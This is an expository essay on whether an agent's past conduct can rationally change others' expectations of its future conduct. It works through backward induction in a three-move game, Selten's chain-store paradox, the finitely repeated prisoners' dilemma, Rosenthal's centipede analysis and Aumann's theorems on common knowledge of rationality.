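# Whether an agent's present conduct can change what others expect it to do later

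## What does it mean to say that conduct now can change expectations about conduct later?

Much of what people do depends on a forecast of what someone else will do later. A bank lends because it expects repayment, and a firm stays out of a market because it expects the firm already there to start a price war. Everyday experience suggests that such forecasts respond to conduct. In their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out that people expect good service from those who have provided it before, and that they distrust a watch offered by a stranger on a subway platform more than a special deal at an established jeweller's. Yet many of the best-known arguments in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on the choices of several parties, assume that an agent's conduct today does not change what others expect of it tomorrow, provided that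 tomorrow's options and stakes are the same. Whether forecasts respond to conduct matters for reputation, deterrence, promises and economic policy, and it can change the outcome of a game with only three moves.

### A game with three moves

Player 1 moves first and can stop or continue. If he continues, player 2 can stop or continue. If she continues too, player 1 makes a last choice between "take", which is better for him, and "give", which leaves him slightly worse off but helps her a lot.

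| Course of play | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 stops | 1 | 3 |
| Both continue, player 1 takes | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue, player 1 gives | 3 | 5 |

*Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) adapts this game from the longer "centipede" game that Rosenthal published in 1981. A game tree is a drawing of such a game, with a point for each choice, a branch for each option and the payoffs at the tips. A subgame is the part of the tree that remains once play has reached a given point. Besides the whole game, there are two subgames here. One begins with player 2's choice, and the other contains only player 1's last choice.

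The payoffs represent everything a player cares about, not just money. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, illustrates this with two partners dividing $100,000. The senior partner can offer the junior partner $50,000 or $30,000, and she can accept or go to court, where she ends up with $20,000. If she cares only about money, she will accept $30,000. If she would give up $10,000 to teach her partner a lesson, she will refuse it, and a senior partner who knows this will offer $50,000. So in the three-move game, the payoffs of 4 and 3 at the last choice already include any gratitude player 1 feels towards player 2 for having continued, and he still prefers to take.

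Backward induction solves a finite game from its last move to its first. At the last choice, player 1 would take 4 rather than 3. Player 2 expects this, so she would stop one move earlier and get 3 rather than 2. Player 1 expects that, so player 1 stops at the first move and gets 2 rather than 1. Player 2 gets 0. Both would have done better if they had reached the last choice, whatever player 1 chose there.

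This reasoning depends on what the players know about one another. Player 2 stops only because she expects player 1 to act on his preferences at the end, and player 1 stops only because he knows that she expects this. Longer games need longer chains of such knowledge, so theorists usually assume common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Backward Induction*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes the assumption as common knowledge that each player will act rationally at every future point where he moves, even if his rationality implies that play will never reach that point.

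The definition of a strategy shows why that last proviso causes trouble. A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every point where the player might have to choose. Player 1's strategy under backward induction is "stop, and at the last choice take". The second half seems unnecessary, since player 1 never reaches the last choice if he stops first. Bonanno offers several ways to make sense of it. Player 1 may be guarding against a slip in carrying out his own plan, or writing instructions for a deputy. Or the second half may be player 2's belief about what player 1 would do, rather than part of player 1's plan. On that reading, "take" is a forecast that player 2 needs only when player 1 has just done something that backward induction ruled out.

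### What the first move may reveal

Suppose, then, that player 1 continues. Player 2 did not expect it. Maybe his hand slipped, in which case she has no reason to change her mind about the last choice. But maybe he has different preferences from those she credited him with, or doesn't reason in the way she assumed, and then he might depart from the expected move at the end as well. Let *q* be the probability that she gives to this further departure, having seen him continue. If she stops she gets 3 for certain. If she continues she can expect

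$$2(1-q) + 5q = 2 + 3q,$$

which is at least 3 whenever *q* is at least 1/3. So she does not have to think it likely that player 1 will give. One chance in three is enough, and at exactly 1/3 she is indifferent.

Player 1 may see this coming. Let *p* be the probability he gives to her continuing. He gets 2 by stopping. If he continues, and means to take at the end, he can expect

$$1(1-p) + 4p = 1 + 3p,$$

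which is at least 2 whenever *p* is at least 1/3. (If he meant to give at the end he would need a *p* of at least 1/2.) Asheim and Brunnschweiler call this the backward induction paradox: a departure from the expected move can make the other player respond in a way that makes the departure worthwhile.

Player 1 need not be unusual in any way. In the calculation, he takes at the end, as backward induction predicts. He profits from player 2's suspicion that he might give, and if she acts on that suspicion, she gets 2 when she could have had 3. She can work this out too. Once she realises that an ordinary player 1 has a reason to continue, his continuing is weaker evidence that he is unusual, and *q* should fall. Economists' models of reputation are designed to calculate how far it falls, which depends on how common she thought unusual players were to begin with. The two thresholds therefore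 establish only that player 2's response would be reasonable given certain beliefs, not that she ought to hold those beliefs.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler show what the argument depends on by changing one feature of the game. They give the last choice to a new person, player 3, who gets the same payoff as player 1 at every outcome. The options and stakes stay the same. But if player 2 treats the choices of different people as independent, she learns nothing about player 3 from what player 1 did. She expects player 3 to take, so she stops, and player 1, foreseeing this, stops at once. In the original game, player 1's surprising move could change player 2's forecast because player 1 was also the person whose next move she had to predict.

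The assumption of independence is questionable. If players 1 and 3 had the same training, for example, she might reasonably judge one by the other. Asheim and Brunnschweiler show that without independence, continuing is again compatible with common belief that everyone is rational and that no one rules anything out entirely. In 2022 they knew of no experiment comparing behaviour in the two games, and they suggest running one.

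### The assumption stated exactly

A player 2 who draws no conclusion from the first move has history-independent expectations. What she expects player 1 to do later depends only on the game that remains, and not on what he has done so far. To put this as a formula, let *h* and *h′* be any two histories, that is, sequences of past moves, that leave the same game to play. Let *a* be any move that the agent might make later in that game. Then

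$$P(a \mid h) = P(a \mid h'),$$

where *P*(*a* | *h*) is the probability that an observer who has seen *h* gives to the agent's choosing *a*, should the occasion arise. "The same game" means the same players with the same options, information and payoffs from that point on. Gains and losses from earlier moves make no difference unless they alter what is now at stake.

In the three-move game, only one history leads to player 2's choice, so we have to compare it with a game in which a referee starts the two players at that choice, without player 1 having moved. If player 2's expectations are history-independent, she assigns the same probability to player 1 later choosing "take" in the referee's game as she does after watching player 1 continue.

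Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that chooses between high and low effort in every period, and a succession of customers who will buy its customised product only if they are confident enough of high effort. If the periods go on forever, the game ahead after a hundred periods of high effort is identical to the game ahead on the first day. Mailath and Samuelson note that nothing in the game's structure gives customers a reason to think high effort more likely now than at the beginning. Most people would find that odd, given the firm's record.

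One reason to assume that earlier moves don't change expectations about later ones is convenience, since a theorist can then solve the end of a game without asking how the players got there. Harsanyi and Selten made a closely related demand on theories of games in 1988, which they called subgame consistency. It requires the behaviour a theory prescribes in a subgame to be "nothing else than the solution to the subgame". Catonini and Penta (2022), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, add a more substantial reason. If unexpected moves are mistakes in carrying out a plan, they don't indicate what the same player intends next.

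Subgame consistency differs slightly from the formula because it restricts a theory's predictions rather than an observer's beliefs. The difference can appear when a subgame has several reasonable continuations. Catonini and Penta propose a method of solving games that admits the same set of continuations after every history, yet allows a surprised player to switch from expecting one of them to expecting another. Ruling out this switch requires a stronger assumption, belief persistence, under which players never revise their beliefs about one another's strategies, however many departures they see. Catonini and Penta attribute belief persistence to the idea of equilibrium, in which players have correct beliefs about one another's plans, and deny that backward induction itself requires it. The three-move game is too simple to show this difference, because player 1 has a single best move at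 the end.

### How expectations could respond

Rejecting the formula means claiming that expectations can respond to conduct, but it leaves open how. They could respond in at least three quite different ways, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

The most familiar way is that observers learn about the agent's type from its acts. Its type is its private characteristics, such as its payoffs or a fixed habit of play, and observers must be unsure of it to have anything to learn. In the example of the firm, customers might think there is a small chance that this firm always makes a high effort. Each time they see high effort when they had expected low, they think this more likely. Mailath and Samuelson reserve the word "reputation" mainly for this process, which is also the natural way for player 2's *q* to rise to 1/3.

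Expectations can also depend on history when no player is uncertain about the others, because the players follow a shared rule that ties later play to earlier play. The standard example is the repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each round both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. If they are patient enough, they can sustain the rule "cooperate until someone defects, and from then on always defect". After a defection, each expects the other to defect because that is the rule, though neither has learned anything new about the other's character. Mailath and Samuelson stress that this link between past and future holds in some equilibria of the repeated game and not in others, so the payoffs alone do not determine whether it exists. Such a rule does not help in the three-move game, because player 1 moves last and no later round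 remains in which to reward him for giving or punish him for taking.

The third possibility is a predictor who can read the agent's policy, the general rule its choices follow, without needing a record of its past acts. Suppose player 2 can reliably tell what player 1's policy is before she moves. If it is "continue, then take", she stops and he gets 1. If it is "continue, then give", she continues and he gets 3, which is more than the 2 he would get by stopping at once. So when she can read his policy, the best one for him to have includes giving. But by the time they reach the last choice, she has already made her forecast, and he would get 4 by taking and only 3 by giving. Whether a rational agent would still give is disputed, and philosophers disagree about the same issue in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a choice that someone has already predicted.

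Ordinary game theory includes an idea distantly similar to the predictor. Bonanno describes a justification of equilibrium called "transparency of reason", on which equally rational players can duplicate each other's reasoning and reach each other's conclusions. But each player then works out what the other will do and picks the best reply. He doesn't ask whether a different choice of his own would have gone together with a different forecast, which is the question a policy-reader raises. That question is also why "conduct changes expectations" describes the policy-reader case only loosely. Player 1's conduct and her forecast both depend on his policy, and it is far from obvious that his act at the end changes anything in her mind.

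### Commitment changes the game

In all three cases player 1's last choice is still between 4 and 3. A commitment alters the choice itself: it is an arrangement that removes or penalises later options, so that a promise or threat will be carried out. Suppose that player 1 can post a bond at the outset and will forfeit 2 if he takes. Taking is now worth 2 to him and giving is worth 3. Player 2 can rely on his giving, so she continues, and so does he, with payoffs of 3 and 5. MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point with slightly different payoffs. If player 1 could bind himself to the generous move on the last day, player 2 would stay in the relationship on the day before, and player 1 would not leave it on the first. A commitment by player 2 to continue would rescue the three-move game too, this time with payoffs of 4 and 2. (It does not always pay to be bound. In matching pennies, where one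 player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, whoever has to show a coin first loses.)

Posting the bond changes expectations about later conduct, but it does so by changing the game. The formula compares only histories that leave the same game to play, so the bond is not a counterexample. A theorist can hold that expectations don't depend on history at all when the remaining game is the same, and still agree that bonds and contracts work.

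The line is easy to blur because a modeller can write other people's future reactions into today's payoffs. Bonanno has an exercise about a kidnapped tortoise named Speedy, whose owner must decide whether to pay a ransom before the kidnapper decides whether to release him. A kidnapper who strikes once and disappears would rather kill Speedy to destroy the evidence, whether or not he is paid, so the owner should not pay. A professional wants people to know that he frees hostages when paid and kills them when not, so the owner should pay. Nothing binds the professional to do this, but his preferences stand in for how future victims will respond to news of what he did. Backward induction gives the expected answer only because his payoffs already include that response. If the later victims are modelled as players, and everyone can identify the last one, that answer may no longer hold, as Selten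 found when he considered a chain store facing a possible competitor in one town after another.

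## Where does backward induction rely on fixed expectations?

In Selten's example, a chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns, and each town has one person with enough capital to open a competing shop. These potential entrants decide one after another whether to enter, from entrant 1 to entrant 20. When someone enters, the store can accommodate her by sharing the market or fight her with a price war that leaves both with nothing. Everyone learns of each decision before the next entrant chooses.

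Reinhard Selten (1974) circulated the game in a working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox*, and published it in 1978. In the working paper, he warned readers not to treat the story as a model of a real situation. He wanted a simple game in which well-informed people could not be expected to behave according to game theory.

| What happens in a town | Entrant gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
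| Entrant comes in, store accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, store fights | 0 | 0 |

The store wants the largest total over all twenty towns, while each entrant cares only about her own. They all know the table, and they can all follow an argument of any length.

### From town 20 back to town 1

Suppose entrant 20 has come in. The store has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates her, which gives it 2 rather than the 0 it would get by fighting. She can foresee this, and she enters because 2 is better than the 1 she gets by staying out. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, writes that this happens "regardless of the past history of the game", and this step relies on history-independent expectations. Each earlier town can turn out in three ways, so entrant 20 may be looking back on any of 3¹⁹ histories, more than a billion. She makes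 the same forecast after every one of them, even if all nineteen of her predecessors entered and the store fought them all.

Because entrant 20's forecast is fixed, she will enter whatever the store does in town 19. Fighting entrant 19 would cost the store 2, which it could recover only by keeping entrant 20 out. So the store accommodates entrant 19, who foresees this and enters. In town 18, a fight could influence only entrants 19 and 20, but both will enter regardless. The same reasoning applies in every town back to the first, so everyone enters and the store never fights.

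Entrant 20 has some reason to ignore the record, because the store may have fought earlier entrants to deter later ones, and after her there is no one left to deter. But a store that accepted the backward induction would have known that deterrence must fail, and would never have tried it. So after nineteen fights she has to conclude that the store doesn't reason as the induction assumes, that its payoffs differ from those in the table, or that it has blundered nineteen times. If the fights were unconnected blunders, she can still expect the store not to fight her. On the other explanations, that forecast needs a further argument, and game theorists disagree about whether common knowledge of rationality can provide one.

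Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, states the orthodox view that, given full information and rationality, there is nothing to learn. The store cannot persuade anyone that it is a predator, because everyone knows it isn't.

The familiar advice to forget bygones makes this easier to accept than it should be. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, list "forget the bygones" among the postulates of backward induction, meaning that players ignore the past and consider only future payoffs. This is sound advice about losses, since the store cannot get back what it lost in earlier price wars and those losses should not affect what it does in town 20. But it doesn't follow that entrant 20 should ignore the price wars as evidence about the store.

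### What deterrence would earn

The store gets 20 × 2 = 40 by accommodating everyone. Suppose instead that it fights the first three entrants, that the next fourteen take the hint and stay out, and that it accommodates the last three, when there is little left to protect. Its total is then

$$3 \times 0 + 14 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 = 76.$$

Compared with accommodating an entrant, the store loses 2 by fighting it and gains 3 if it stays out. Fighting can therefore be worthwhile even if the entrants aren't especially timid. If ten entered and met a price war before the next seven stayed out, the store would still finish with 41.

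Trockel considers entrant 8, who has seen the store fight seven times. If she trusts the abstract argument and enters, she risks the same treatment. If she and the following entrants up to number 16 stay out, the store earns 45 from those nine towns alone. She can therefore see the seven fights as the choices of a perfectly rational store, and staying out as rational for her too.

This reasoning is circular, though, because the fights make sense if later entrants stay out, and they stay out if they expect more fights. An entrant who gives probability *f* to a fight expects 2(1 − *f*) from entering, so she stays out only if *f* is at least 1/2. The totals show how much the store would gain if the entrants' expectations responded in this way, but not whether they would.

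### Selten's answer

Selten called the two lines of thought the induction theory and the deterrence theory. He accepted the induction theory as logically valid but said he would follow the deterrence theory if he had to play as the store. In the passage that Kaneko and Ishikawa quote, he adds that most people seemed to share this inclination. Mathematically trained people could see that the induction was valid, but they would "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". Deterrence is attractive in practice because the store can expect far more than 40, even if a good many entrants test it first.

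Selten proposed that people make decisions on three levels, to explain how someone can understand an argument and still sensibly decline to act on it. On the routine level, they do what has worked in situations that seem similar, often by crude standards of similarity. On the level of imagination, they picture how events might unfold after each option. On the level of reasoning, they analyse the situation deliberately, using explicit assumptions. The levels can produce different answers, and people choose between them on the routine level. They don't automatically choose the answer they reached by reasoning, because it depends on a simplified model whose assumptions they first had to imagine.

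A store manager who pictures the next few towns after a price war will expect nervous entrants, while one who reasons back from town 20 will reach the backward-induction result. Selten thought a simpler explanation might be enough for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that players may come to value the cooperative relationship itself, but he found this kind of explanation less satisfactory for the chain store.

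He explains deterrence as a product of limited rationality and accepts that fully rational players would follow the induction. That concedes a lot, because it is not obvious that an entrant of unlimited intelligence would have to disregard nineteen price wars. A theory of how ordinary people think cannot settle whether she would.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

The same argument applies to two players who know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. In the last round nobody can reward or punish what they do, so both defect. In round 99 each knows the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so both defect then too, and so on back to the first round. *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games* credits this argument to the 1957 textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

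Luce and Raiffa did not believe the conclusion that players would defect in every round. In their example, each player gets 0.9 per round if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. They accepted mutual defection as the solution for a single round, but not for 100 rounds, where it would give each player 10 instead of 90. They expected unspoken collusion to develop because both players know they will meet again and can retaliate. They also thought a player should not settle on defection while there was any doubt that the opponent would do the same.

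With their payoffs, very little doubt is needed. Suppose the other player either always defects or cooperates until someone defects against him. A player can find out which by cooperating in the first round. He loses 0.1 if the other player always defects. If the other player is cooperative, he can earn 90.1 (99 rounds of cooperation and a defection at the end) instead of the 10.9 he would get by defecting from the start. The test is worth making if the chance of meeting a cooperative player is above about one in 800, but only because the player will use the first round to predict the rest. If his expectations were history-independent, he would learn nothing from it.

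Early experiments seemed to contradict Luce and Raiffa. Lave (1960) reports in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that these experiments found little cooperation. His own found much more, and he attributes the difference to experimental technique.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In the chain-store game, as Rasmusen points out, "always fight" and "never enter" form such an equilibrium. Backward induction excludes it because the store would not carry out its threat in town 20. In the repeated dilemma, by contrast, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round. If the players correctly foresee each other's plans, both know that the last round will bring defection. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, since defecting there cannot bring a punishment worse than the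 one already coming. This version of the argument assumes that the players know each other's plans from the start, which Luce and Raiffa doubted, but it needs no assumption about what a player would think after a surprise.

### Separate agents and independent mistakes

Three years before the chain-store paper appeared in print, Selten had supplied a formal reason for ignoring the record. He was working on a different problem. A theory of games has to specify what players would do even at points they should never reach, and his earlier definition of equilibrium did not handle some of those points satisfactorily. His 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, introduced a stricter definition, which Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, describe as the first of many based on "trembles". At every decision point,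 a player has some small chance of making each wrong move. The theorist works out what everyone should do given those chances, then lets them shrink towards zero. Because every point now has some probability of being reached, what a player should expect there is always well defined.

Selten gave each decision point its own agent. The agents of one player share that player's payoffs, but each chooses separately and makes its own mistakes. In the chain-store game, the store has a different agent in town 20 for each of about a billion possible histories, and the agent who would face entrant 20 after nineteen price wars has not fought any of them. Asheim and Brunnschweiler used the same device for a single move when they gave player 1's last move in the three-move game to a third player.

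The effect on expectations is easy to calculate. Let *ε* be the chance that any one of the store's agents fights by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, then the probability that entrant 20 gives to a fight, having seen nineteen, is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{20}}{\varepsilon^{19}} = \varepsilon.$$

Nineteen fights leave her exactly where she began. She has seen something almost impossible and draws no conclusion from it.

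Now suppose that there is one chance in a million that the store has a fixed habit of fighting everyone, and that otherwise it fights by mistake in one town out of a hundred. Three mistakes in a row also have a probability of one in a million. After three fights, then, the two explanations are about equally likely, and entrant 4 should put the chance of another fight slightly above 1/2, which is enough to keep her out. After a fourth fight the habit would be about a hundred times likelier than a run of bad luck. (This overstates the evidence if an ordinary store might fight for show, a possibility that the reputation models of 1982 take into account.)

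So the argument depends mostly on mistakes being independent. That assumption is reasonable for a slip of the hand, but much less so for a mistaken theory of competition or a manager's bad temper, since either is likely to last from one town to the next. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) treats perfect equilibrium as one of several formal versions of the idea that rational players pursue their future goals "no matter what happened in the past". The game theorist Rothe points out that this requires observers to keep regarding an opponent as rational after watching him depart from rational play.

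In another version of Selten's 1975 theory, a player makes a mistake in choosing a whole plan instead of a single move, so one mistake can affect several towns. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, finds that, apart from special coincidences among the payoffs, this version selects the same equilibria as a method that slightly changes the payoffs and adds a small probability that players follow fixed patterns of behaviour. The assumption of separate agents, rather than small mistakes as such, therefore prevents entrants from learning.

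Trockel tried to restore deterrence without introducing any doubt about the store's payoffs. In his version, the store chooses its response in each town before it knows whether the entrant will come in, and the entrant decides without seeing that choice. He considers this an equally correct description of Selten's story, because the response takes effect only if she enters. If the store is certain that she will stay out, it loses nothing by choosing to fight. Fighting and staying out can therefore be best replies to each other even in town 20, and entrants can follow a rule of staying out after a fight and entering otherwise. But if there is any chance that entrant 20 will come in by mistake, the store does better to choose accommodation, and deterrence then fails in town 20 and, by backward induction, in the earlier towns.

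### Rosenthal's fallible players

The American economist Robert Rosenthal objected to a different part of the induction, the assumption that later players are certain to choose what is best for them. His paper *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981) begins with a choice he had put to many people. You can take a sum of money or leave the decision to a stranger, who will choose between nothing for either of you and a million dollars for you with one dollar for herself. A self-interested stranger will take her dollar, so in theory you should turn down any sum below a million. Nearly everyone Rosenthal asked would settle for less, even when told that the stranger was very sensible and that neither of them would ever learn who the other was.

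He proposed that players treat one another's later moves as they would treat chance events. They should give each move a probability, then work backwards as usual. A later player might simply make a mistake, or might not think the game worth analysing to the end. She might also have a different idea of what is rational. Rosenthal declined to offer a general formula for the probabilities, but to illustrate the method he supposed that a player picks the better of two moves with probability

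$$\min(1,\; 0.5 + 0.4D),$$

where *D* is the difference in utility between them. When the moves are equally good the choice is a coin toss, and when one is better by 1.25 or more the player is certain to choose it. Both players know that this rule describes them both.

Rosenthal applied his rule to the game later named the centipede, of which the three-move game is a shortened version. Here too the players take turns to stop or go on, and ordinary backward induction ends the game at the first move. If both go on to the end, each gets 10. The table works backwards from the last move. Rosenthal worked through the last three moves, and the remaining rows apply his rule to the same pattern of payoffs.

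| Moves from the end | Who moves | Payoffs to players 1 and 2 from stopping | Mover's expected payoff from going on | Chance of going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Player 2 | 7, 11 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | Player 1 | 8, 8 | 7.3 | 0.22 |
| 3rd | Player 2 | 5, 9 | 8.64 | 0.36 |
| 4th | Player 1 | 6, 6 | 6.01 | 0.50 |
| 5th | Player 2 | 3, 7 | 7.45 | 0.68 |
| 6th | Player 1 | 4, 4 | 5.04 | 0.92 |
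| 7th | Player 2 | 1, 5 | 7.03 | 1 |

At the last move, player 2 prefers 11 to 10, a difference of 1, so she stops with probability 0.9. One move earlier, player 1 gets 8 by stopping and can expect 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 by going on. He still prefers to stop, but by only 0.7, so he goes on with probability 0.22. If he had been sure that player 2 would stop, his margin would have been 1 and his chance of going on only 0.1. Her small chance of going on makes him more likely to go on, which in turn makes going on more attractive to her at the move before. By the fourth move from the end, going on is slightly better than stopping, and by the seventh it is certain.

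In this process, each probability depends only on the payoffs still to come, so the players' expectations don't depend on past moves. The players still cooperate for most of the game. Cooperation in a finite game therefore doesn't by itself show that players have learned from each other's conduct.

The result is sensitive to the coefficient. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.4, player 2 would be certain to stop at the last move, player 1 would be certain to stop before her, and the game would end at once. Rosenthal acknowledges that utility has no natural scale, so the coefficient is meaningful only relative to the scale he chose. He claims that the same compounding occurs in a class of games, whenever the probability of a worse move depends strongly enough on how little the player loses by making it, and he includes the chain store game in that class.

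### Does the method work for the chain store?

Rosenthal discusses the chain store in one paragraph, without giving the details. If entrant 20 is not quite sure the store will accommodate her, she has less to gain by entering. According to Rosenthal, this reduces the store's incentive to accommodate entrant 19, so a fight is more likely in town 19 than in town 20, and the effect grows with each earlier town until a large share of the entrants stay out.

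The calculation does not support this if the probabilities follow the same kind of rule as in the centipede. On Selten's payoffs, a coefficient of 0.4 makes the store certain to accommodate entrant 20, so this example uses 0.1. The store then accommodates her with probability 0.7. She expects 1.4 from entering and 1 from staying out, so she enters with probability 0.54. Town 20 is therefore worth about 3.06 to the store on average. In town 19, the store can expect 2 + 3.06 if it accommodates the entrant and 0 + 3.06 if it fights her. The difference is still exactly 2, so the chance of a fight is still 0.3. The same is true in every other town, so deterrence does not build up. Almost half the entrants stay out, just as often in town 20 as in town 1, but they do so by mistake, because entering is always the better choice on these estimates.

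In the centipede game, only a player who continues reaches the later part of the game, and later players' errors make that part more valuable. The chain store faces the same remaining towns whether it fights or accommodates. Later errors change the value of those towns equally either way, so they cannot make fighting the better choice.

The store can have a reason to fight in town 19 if entrant 20 pays attention to what happened to entrant 19. Suppose that a fight there lowers by *r* the probability that entrant 20 enters, and that the store would accommodate her if she did. The store loses 2 by fighting and gains 3*r* on average, so fighting is worthwhile if *r* is greater than 2/3. That is a large change to expect in one entrant. Earlier in the game, a fight can influence many entrants, so each needs to change less. With ten towns still to come, it would be enough for the probability of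 entry to fall by an average of about seven percentage points in each.

Rosenthal's general approach allows such a response, because he lets players base their probabilities on anything they consider relevant. Earlier in the paper, he describes a player who gets to move only if the other has already departed from every equilibrium, and asks whether she should ignore that evidence. He thinks it is hopeless to answer this question without information that the game tree leaves out. The entrants in his chain-store game need an answer, because without one they have no reason to expect more fights after a fight than after an accommodation.

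## Does common knowledge of rationality justify the assumption?

Rosenthal thought that a game tree contains too little information to settle what a player should believe after a move that every equilibrium rules out. The usual way to fill the gap is to assume common knowledge of rationality. Player 2 must then, it seems, expect player 1 to take at the last choice of the three-move game, whatever he did at the first. But in the late 1980s several philosophers and economists noticed that player 2 needs her knowledge of player 1's rationality only if he continues, and that by continuing he gives her a reason to doubt that he is rational.

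### The objection step by step

In the three-move game, the objection goes as follows:

1. Backward induction concludes that a rational player 1 stops at once. This relies on what player 2 would think if he continued: that he is rational and so will take.
2. But if he continued, he would be doing what, according to backward induction, no rational player does.
3. She would then have to give up some of her beliefs, and one of them might be her belief that he is rational.
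4. If she no longer expected him to take, she might continue. Player 1 would then do better by continuing too, and backward induction would have given him no good reason to stop.

Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, list several beliefs she might doubt: that player 1 is rational, that he believes she is rational, or that he believes she believes he is. Not all of these doubts help him. Suppose she decides that he is rational but wrongly thought she would continue. Then he will take at the end, so she should stop. In such a short game, only a doubt about his last choice can change her reply, and only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that he will give. The other doubts matter more in longer games, where a player may go on because he thinks someone else will.

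Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, identifies two doubtful expectations behind backward induction. Players expect everyone to act rationally at every point in the game tree, and they expect everyone to keep this confidence even at points that only irrational play could reach. A long run of irrational moves might weaken both a player's own disposition to act rationally and other people's confidence that he will. This second effect conflicts with history-independent expectations. If irrationality does tend to persist, observers who lose confidence are interpreting the evidence correctly.

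### Four critics

Ken Binmore, Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit with Robert Sugden published versions of the objection between 1987 and 1989. They drew different conclusions from it, which *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* (Dekel and Gul 1997) helps to clarify.

Binmore concluded that the standard models are incomplete. Rational players might not follow their backward-induction strategies after a player departs from the expected path, and a model in which everyone is rational cannot describe what they would do instead.

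In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), Bicchieri argues that the usual assumption of common knowledge creates paradoxes. In the three-move game, the induction needs only limited knowledge. Player 1 will stop if he knows that player 2 is rational and that she knows he would take at the last move. But suppose player 2 also knows that he knows this, and that he is rational at the first move. She can then deduce that he will stop, so if he continues, what she sees contradicts what she is supposed to know.

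Reny worked with certainty instead of knowledge. A player who is certain of something gives it probability 1 but can still be wrong. Dekel and Gul cite him for the conclusion that common certainty of rationality does not imply backward induction. Even if the players start with this common certainty, they may no longer have it at the point where the induction depends on it.

Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, examine whether the players themselves can use backward induction. Two people who will play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times are supposed to reason back from the last round. To do this, they have to assume that, however they have played until then, they will still be rational in the last round and still think each other rational. Pettit and Sugden consider this assumption unjustified. If they are right, the players can't prove at the outset that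 cooperating would be a mistake, though it doesn't follow that they should cooperate.

### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann replied with a proof. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he showed that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where everyone sees every earlier move, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. (The theorem needs a condition on ties, since a player who is indifferent between two moves may rationally choose either.)

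Aumann's model consists of a set of possible states, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player may not know which state is actual, but she knows whatever is true in all the states she can't rule out. She always knows her own strategy, and no player can know anything false.

A player is rational at a given point if she knows of no other strategy that would give her more from that point on. Aumann calls players substantively rational if they meet this standard at every point where they might have to choose, including points that they know play will not reach. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, write the theorem as

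$$CK(R) \subseteq I.$$

*R* is the set of states in which everyone is rational in this sense, *CK*(*R*) is the set in which that fact is common knowledge, and *I* is the set in which everyone has the backward-induction strategy.

In the three-move game, the proof follows the usual induction. Player 1's strategy must include "take", because he knows that 4 is more than 3. Player 2 knows that he is rational at that point, so she knows that his strategy includes "take". Her own strategy must therefore include "stop". Player 1 also knows this, so he stops at once.

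The proof depends only on what the players know before the first move. Aumann sees no need for that knowledge to persist after an unexpected move, because player 1 stops in every state where rationality is common knowledge. The question of what player 2 would think if player 1 continued therefore concerns a case that the assumption excludes. Aumann also stressed how demanding the assumption is. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, quotes him as calling it "ideal" in the sense of an ideal gas, and Balkenborg and Winter note his earlier finding that a small lack of common knowledge can lead to a very different outcome.

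This answers the charge of inconsistency, since Aumann's premises never have to hold after player 1 has continued. But it does not justify assuming that expectations stay fixed. Player 2's plan is for a point she can reach only if player 1 does something she knew he wouldn't do, and Aumann assesses the plan by what she knew before he did it. He therefore assumes that her forecast of the last choice would not change, and gives no reason why it wouldn't.

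### Rationality only where play goes

Much of the criticism, including an exchange between Binmore and Aumann in 1996, concerned the requirement that players be rational at points that play never reaches. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) showed that this requirement is unnecessary in that game. The first player still stops at once if it is common knowledge at the start only that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach, which Aumann calls material rationality.

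The idea is to look for the last point that play could possibly reach, and then to show that the player before it should already have stopped. In the three-move game:

1. Suppose that play could reach the last choice. Player 1 would be rational there, so he would take.
2. Player 2 would know this when she continued. She would therefore be choosing 2 over the 3 she could have for stopping, which is irrational at a point that she has actually reached. So play can't reach the last choice.
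3. Suppose that play could reach player 2's choice. She would have to stop there, because play goes no further.
4. Player 1 would know this when he continued, so he would be choosing 1 over 2. That is irrational too, so he must stop at the first move.

Aumann points out that this proof makes no claim about how players "would" act if play "were" to reach some other point. It works because each player who continues could have ended the game instead, for a payoff that he or she can read off the tree without forecasting anything.

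In other games, common knowledge of material rationality may not be enough. In a single town of the chain-store game, for example, an entrant who knows that the store plans to fight rationally stays out. The store then never has to respond, so its foolish plan doesn't make it materially irrational, and the outcome differs from that of backward induction.

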